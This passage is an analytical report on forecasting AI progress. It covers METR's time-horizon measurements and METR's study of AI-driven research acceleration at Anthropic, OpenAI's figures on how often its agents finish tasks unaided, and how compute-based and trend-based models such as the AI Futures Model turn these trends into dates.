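Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *α* reflects how capable the AI is, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80% the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is shorter, at 2^((*α* − ln 4)/*β*) minutes.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's values for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points has a *β* of about 0.56 and predicts the following:

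| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A 50% chance of success at about two hours is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of one AI on one task either all succeeded or all failed.

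Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that the AI works unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

The human times are approximate too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. The contractors also start without background on the task, so METR compares them to new hires and thinks their times are longer than an experienced employee would need.

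### Doubling times and the newest values

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, which means tenfold growth a year instead of roughly threefold. In January, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is also a doubling about every 3.5 months.

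The 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace. The longest one METR had measured was about 1.5 hours in April 2026 and about 3 hours in May. The May figure is seven times GPT-5's 25 minutes from nine months earlier, which works out to a doubling about every three months. The jump from April to May doesn't show that growth had sped up to a doubling every month, because the record only changes when METR tests a better model.

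In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its test suite from 14 to 31. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI completes nearly every task in a suite, the results show that its time horizon is long but not how long.

METR published an extended version on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks and tasks they estimate would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Faisal gives the original chart's doubling time as about four months, which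 makes the trend look steady, but growth is about twice as fast as it was under the seven-month doubling time METR first announced.

### Equal steps on the chart

Nguyen and Fithian found that a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder for an AI than a rise from 3 minutes to 30, though the two look the same size on METR's chart. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, they estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI that can do a 3-minute task can nearly do a 30-minute one.

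This weakens the evidence from older models, several of which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but it does not overturn the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimate of each AI's underlying ability, without converting it into time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

The finding matters more for extrapolation. Nobody knows whether the flat stretch is the only one, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than today's 30-hour maximum should follow the same line. An AI's time horizon could jump from a week to a month if month-long tasks turn out to be little harder than week-long ones, or it could stall.

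The time a task takes people is also a worse guide to its difficulty for AI outside software. It predicted AI success poorly when METR tested models on understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In a separate test of judgement, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

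Companies can train models intensively on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, but choosing a research direction gives no quick signal of success. A chart made mostly from checkable tasks will therefore overstate an AI's ability to do research alone.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A faster feedback loop in AI research should appear first inside AI companies. Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a small team did so from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of its findings.

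The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys of productivity. It interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and the company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

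thezvi points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Three newer internal models, which finished training between July and October, make that reading harder to defend.

The ratio also depends on how slow the earlier period was. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. OpenAI has published a comparable figure for itself. Its internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты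 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the part of its evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

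The index could also understate progress. Its mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

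Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Both points are reasonable. With the redactions, forecasters can compare the 1.9 figure with outside data, but mostly can't do the same for the explanation behind it.

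METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that was likely to stop progress within twelve months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

The result was immediately useful because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI. The policy, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), also requires it to be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling. In August Anthropic put its speed-up below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in its stock-market listing filing that it has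 crossed the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other causes were more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR thinks they do not explain why it lasted. The speed-up also began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. According to Anthropic, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August.

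The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training compute but not the compute researchers use for experiments. Companies try many ideas on small models before the main training run, and more chips let them try more.

Tadepalli's calculation uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety:

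$$\text{software progress}\;\propto\;L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

The model's inputs include research labour, human or AI, and compute for experiments. If this compute grew at twice its usual rate and nothing else changed, the model predicts that overall capabilities would advance 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026) thinks above-trend growth in compute is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli's paper, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that scaling compute in proportion to AI's help would bring AI's share of the speed-up below half.

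This argument is partly about how to attribute the speed-up. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because AI that improves itself could keep accelerating research, whereas compute can grow faster than usual only while the company can obtain the chips.

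### Staff reports of uplift

The other half of the dispute concerns uplift, or how much faster people work with AI. Anthropic staff who used the newest internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. They had reported about half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

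There are good reasons to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. In April, Anthropic staff reported roughly fourfold productivity gains from Mythos Preview. Greenblatt's best guess, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was about 1.55-fold.

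Estimates based on output are higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

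Tadepalli tests the large figures by asking what a company would give up for them. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Greenblatt's equation implies that Anthropic should rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than go without it:

$$7^{0.55}\approx2.9,\qquad (1-0.91)^{0.45}\approx\frac{1}{2.9}$$

It should also prefer to lose 98% of its researchers. That figure follows if 49 times as many people do only seven times as much work, because they duplicate effort and wait for one another. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

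OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff a similar question. At the median, they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the newest coding agents for three months. Under the same assumptions, 30% of compute corresponds to an uplift of 1.34 and 40% of headcount to 1.29. Tadepalli rounds both to 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

Multiplying that by the 1.24 for doubled growth in compute gives about 1.4, the same as Ord's estimate and well below METR's 2. This agreement weakly supports a lower figure, since both inputs are guesses about Anthropic and one comes from another company's staff. The survey also compared the newest agents with GPT-5.2, a model METR had measured by February 2026, so 1.3 is the gain over older AI rather than over no AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be a little higher than 1.3.

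*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a measurement that does not rely on self-reported speed. In comparisons of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is one of the few signs of progress in judgement, which METR found lacking in its November tasks. The two tests differ, since choosing between options is easier than inventing a useful evaluation from scratch.

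### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on tasks that its own researchers hand them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November edition, estimates how often they finished without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the averages. In October agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the increase. Such a change could bias the figures upward if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, or downward if they began delegating harder ones.

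Researchers still come up with most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the pretraining team credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, team members said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

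OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is consistent with this claim, because people can help and correct a system that works under their direction. But it does show that such a system is still far from being able to work unsupervised.

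### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Benchmark designers pick tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, which excludes much of the messiness of ordinary work. He adds that the gap is growing. At 80% success, the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

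A rough calculation from OpenAI's table supports the first claim. If the typical length is about three hours in the shorter group and six in the longer one, a curve of the kind METR fits gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. By this estimate, the horizon for real work doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. METR's extended suite puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

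Some of the gap comes from comparing AI with different people. OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, while METR's are for contractors who are new to each task and take longer. A job that takes an insider two hours might take an outsider a day. Most of the rest probably comes from the untidiness that Naam describes. METR doesn't dispute this, and warns on its time horizons page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

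AI could still help substantially with research despite the lower figures, because OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish alone, and an agent that completes most of a task can still save its user hours. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. Spending is a weak measure of benefit, though, particularly when the company supplies the agents to its own staff.

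### From a measurement to a date

To get a date from a time horizon, a forecaster has to choose a target length and a rate of growth. Starting from an 80% horizon of 3 hours in May 2026, the dates are:

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Early 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |

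The spread of almost four years is much narrower than the spread in expert opinion, but it is misleading because it depends on the assumptions that difficulty keeps rising evenly with task length, that the growth rate stays constant, and that an AI with a year-long horizon on software tasks could do whatever the forecaster is interested in. METR's measurements provide no evidence for the third assumption outside computing. Starting instead from the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI would move all four dates later.

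METR's Anthropic study bears on whether the growth rate is itself rising. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of the study. It covers progress on well-specified tasks at one company over about a year, and gives no evidence on whether better AI research would lead to superintelligence.

OpenAI's question about trade-offs may be the closest published measurement to any of the milestones. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of the team, while the Automated Coder milestone requires that a company would give up all of its software engineers to keep AI. The questions also differ in that OpenAI asked about three months, about whole teams instead of engineers, and about falling back to GPT-5.2 instead of giving up AI. Falling back to an older model is a smaller loss than giving up AI altogether, so the answer to the full question would probably be higher than 40%. If OpenAI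 repeats the survey with the milestone's wording, the median could be compared directly with the 100% that the definition requires.

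## Models that turn compute and capability trends into dates

Some forecasters put their choice of target and growth rate into a model, so that others can change one number and see how far the date moves. Older models compare computers with the human brain, while newer ones start from tests of AI systems and allow for AI speeding up its own development.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody would build transformative AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projected when a company could afford that much. She based the computation estimates on biology, so the method is called "biological anchors".

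Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already asked when a computer would run as fast as the brain. Cotra asked about training a system, which takes far more computation than running one, so her question was closer to the one an AI company faces.

One of the anchors is a human lifetime. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. Cotra put the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations. Estimates of the computation needed to train a brain-sized neural network with current methods fall in between. Cotra gave each anchor a weight.

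To get from computation to a date, Cotra projected how much companies would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how efficient algorithms would become. A better algorithm counts as extra computation, and the combined total is known as effective compute. If all three grow steadily, the wait in years is

$$T=\frac{\log_2(R/C)}{1/d_s+1/d_h+1/d_a}$$

Here *R* is the computation needed, *C* is the effective compute of today's largest training run, and *d_s*, *d_h* and *d_a* are the doubling times of spending, hardware and algorithms.

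If spending doubles every 2 years and the other two factors double every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, and a system that needs a billion times today's effective compute is 23 years away. If spending stops growing after ten years because no company can afford more, the system is 31 years away. A tenfold error in *R* moves the date by less than three years while spending is still growing. But the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which moves the date by more than forty years at the same growth rate.

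Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to take over research would be enough to count as transformative.

### Letting AI speed up the research

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE (from the research group Epoch AI), estimate the requirement as Cotra did but add a feedback loop. They divide AI research into many tasks, and a forecaster sets how much more effective compute it takes to automate 100% of the tasks than to automate 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, more research gets done, algorithms improve faster, and effective compute grows faster in turn. Each improvement also takes more research than the one before, which weakens the loop.

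The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the dates these models give. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

### A worked extrapolation

The AI Futures Project no longer estimates the requirement from the brain, because it thinks that extending the trend in METR's time horizons is better evidence. A plain extension of the trend takes one line:

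$$\text{months}=d\,\log_2\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

Here *d* is the doubling time in months. The longest 80% horizon in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours, which is 5.75 doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Those doublings would take 23 months if each takes four months, and 40 months if each takes seven.

AI could shorten the wait by making each doubling arrive sooner. Suppose the pace rises smoothly until it is *s* times today's by the time the target is reached. The wait is then multiplied by (1 − 1/*s*)/ln *s*:

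| Pace at the end, compared with today | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 23 months | 40 months |
| Twice as fast | 17 months | 29 months |
| Four times as fast | 12 months | 22 months |

The faster pace has to be compared with today's, because the current doubling time already includes whatever help AI gives now. The numbers also hold only if there are no diminishing returns. If good ideas become harder to find, a company whose researchers work twice as fast will not make progress twice as fast for long.

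The forecast date depends as much on the starting point as on the speed-up. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. If task length starts at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month after 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, in late 2029. Naam reports slower growth, which would push the date later.

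### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. It simulates a leading AI company thousands of times with different settings, instead of using a straight line.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding, up to the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend, expressed in effective compute instead of calendar time. It then accounts for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, investment and staff, which would flatten the trend, and for AI's help with research, which steepens it. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the one before, the group argues, because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must reach infinity at some point.

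Once coding is automated, the company still needs people for research taste, which in the model also covers selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when the stage begins, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

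In the model's last stage, AI improves itself up to the limits of intelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

How quickly this happens depends largely on *b*, the ratio of the time one doubling of AI's contribution to research takes to the time the previous doubling took, if only research taste improves. This is Good's question about the length of each redesign. In the model behind *AI 2027*, *b* was about 0.7, so all the doublings together would take about 3.3 times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, *b* is 1.2, and the fifth doubling takes about twice as long as the first. The estimate is very uncertain, with *b* below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Superintelligence is still possible when *b* is above 1, because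 the company keeps adding chips, but it takes longer.

The group says plainly that only some of these settings rest on data:

| Input | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of released models | METR's tests |
| Growth of the leading company's computing power and staff | Past growth, with the authors' judgement about when it slows |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |
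| How much AI speeds up coding today | Surveys and experiments that disagree, then judgement |
| How much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median one | Judgement, at about four times |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last | Judgement, supported by the argument about infinity |
| The horizon that amounts to an AC | Judgement |

In February 2026, METR published a simpler version with eight parameters, built by Thomas Kwa, which gives 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Lifland's median for an AC was early 2032 at the time, so the larger model's extra detail probably mattered less than the assumptions the two models share.

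### The critique by titotal

*AI 2027* came with the code of an earlier model. In June 2025 a writer known as titotal went through that code and found that the forecast depended heavily on the curve assumed for the time horizon.

One variant of the model included a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The lengths then form a series that adds up to ten times the first doubling. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its length at the start. Applied to the extrapolation above, this curve gives the following waits for a working month:

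| Horizon today | Constant four-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1 minute | 53 months | 30 months |

Starting from a horizon 186 times shorter delays the forecast date by 30 months on the constant trend but by only 12 on the second curve. A forecast that uses the second curve therefore depends more on the choice of curve than on what AI can do now.

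The curve also mattered in the authors' own results. With every other setting at its median, this variant gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and in September 2028 on the constant one. (The superhuman coder was the old model's main milestone, and is harder than an AC. It stands for an AI that does as much as a company would if all its coders matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.)

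The authors accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not look like a typical run of their model, and apologised. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, which relied on the gap between public models and those inside companies. They also accepted that a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks might not belong in the other variant of the model. They defended guessing the maximum score when fitting that benchmark, saying a guess was better than no fit at all. The following month, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

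They kept the accelerating curve as an option, and the newer model is still sensitive to it. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching to a constant trend delayed the forecast AC date by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the constant trend gave 2030.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines the shape of the curve by fitting several curves to four measures of AI ability and testing each on data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, including METR's 50% horizon. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines with different slopes, which suggests that growth moved to a faster steady rate and is not, so far, heading for infinity. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had explained such a change by saying that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error,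 and would not be able to keep increasing it at that pace.

### The forecasts, April 2025 to November 2026

Each forecaster adjusts the model's result for whatever they think it leaves out. The dates below are these adjusted medians, and the milestone differs between rows because the group changed what it was forecasting.

| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reason for the move |
|---|---|---|---|
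| April 2025 | TED-AI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030; TED-AI: 2031 | – |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | AC: late 2029; TED-AI: December 2030 | AC: early 2032; TED-AI: January 2035 | A new model in which early AI helps research less |
| April 2026 | AC: mid-2028; TED-AI: about mid-2029 | AC: mid-2030; TED-AI: about mid-2033 | Time horizons doubled faster than expected |
| August 2026 | SAR: about the end of 2028 | SAR: around 2030 | Little change, but new ways to date the AC |
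| November 2026 | SAR: 2027 | SAR: 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 comes from the same November update.

These shifts are much smaller than the earlier ones. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and roughly 2050 in early 2020 (both inferred from a probability he gave for 2040). It was 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, after he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and to 2031 by April 2025. Neither forecaster had the current model for most of this period.

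Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, gave later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He put the chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

### Five years later in December 2025

The December model put the superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median settings, five years later than the old model's accelerating variant. The group traced the difference to four changes:

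- About two years came from AI helping less with research before it can automate coding.
- Updated settings, mostly for the growth of the time horizon, added about a year.
- Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff added another.
- Counting the compute needed for experiments, which the old model had left out, added the last.

Part of the two-year shift came from correcting the old model, which implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast, with no diminishing returns. The old model also had a bug that made AI's help grow too quickly between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. Most of the five-year shift therefore reflects better modelling, and the group says new evidence about AI mattered less.

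Lifland had partly allowed for this. In April 2025 the model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he couldn't see. He made the same kind of adjustment in December, when he moved the new model's date for an AC about a year and a half later.

### What the newspapers compared

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team kept the scenario in the year he considered most likely, partly because the date "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested in the post that readers treat the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

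The newspapers that reported a delay in January 2026 compared that most likely year with new figures that were often not medians either. The figures on the group's website were the model's output with every setting at its median, which can differ from the median of all the simulations. If a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2030, setting both to their medians puts the milestone in 2030. But the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the true median is later. The website also showed results from Lifland's settings by default, which several articles presented as Kokotajlo's view.

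Other outlets repeated the error. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from the Romanian news channel Antena 3, retells the *Guardian* story with a move from 2027 to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, though it mentions that 2027 had been a most likely date and that others on the team expected later ones. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported May 2031 for AGI and July 2034 for superintelligence, and called this a delay of about four years. The article attributes the delay to physical limits such as electricity, data centres and chip supply, but in the group's own breakdown, slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one year of the five.

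Lifland's median date for TED-AI had moved by about four years, and Kokotajlo's by less. The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that its article contained an error.

### Earlier again in 2026

In April the group moved its forecast about a year and a half in the other direction. METR had released a revised test suite that showed a faster trend, and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also pointed to the popularity of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

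Kokotajlo changed his target as well. He had thought an AC would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year after using Claude Opus 4.6, based on an impression that no benchmark could confirm. On a constant trend from the 1.5 hours METR had measured by then, reaching three working years would take 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling, and reaching one working year would take 42 months at 4 months per doubling. The new doubling time accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved, and the new target for the other 6.

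Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of dating it and gave most weight to uplift in coding. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

$$\text{months}=d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly a lower bound, based on a METR experiment. METR itself considered the experiment's results too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives 44 months, or spring 2030.

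The doubling time was just as uncertain. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo adjusted that to about 3.5 months because the last survey concerned an unusually strong model, then raised it to 5, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The other new method extrapolates revenue. In the simplest version, from the December post, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, in six years, at the end of 2031. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take until 2035. No industry has ever kept up such growth, and the August version ties revenue to AI's capability and uses a slower rate to try to account for this.

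Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for an AC, but he had chosen the settings for all of them, so they are less independent than they look. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, with one exception, but that unconscious bias is possible.

The August update also settled whether the group's dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The group had never decided this, and some authors had been assuming that they didn't. Since August, every forecast has been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This change alone could explain part of any difference from earlier dates.

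### The November forecast

Less than three months later the group changed its mind again, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's 1.9-fold pace with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase, and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in the model and found that the speedup reached 1.7 in about April 2027, five months later.

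The team then used several methods to date an SAR:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, extended | Late 2027 |
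| Productivity gains reported by staff, extended | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. Staff probably exaggerate in their reports, which would make the last date too early. All five also depend on information about one company, most of which the company itself provided, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be.

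The team got the February date by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's estimate and taking the median of the rest. In the typical run that was kept, AI's research taste reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026, so little progress was left to make. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because AI's contribution had to grow more slowly than in most of the runs that passed the first filter.

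Filtering treats the 1.7 as known, although METR called the 80% a guess. Suppose the model's 4% was a fair estimate, and that METR would report what it did 80% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. The chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7 then rises from 4% to 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that it falls in the slower range the team discarded. The team could fairly answer that such a surprise is a reason to distrust the 4%. It lists possible faults in the model, but could not reach strong conclusions about which was responsible.

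Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median forecast for an SAR moved from around 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thought the people who shifted their forecasts this far were mostly catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

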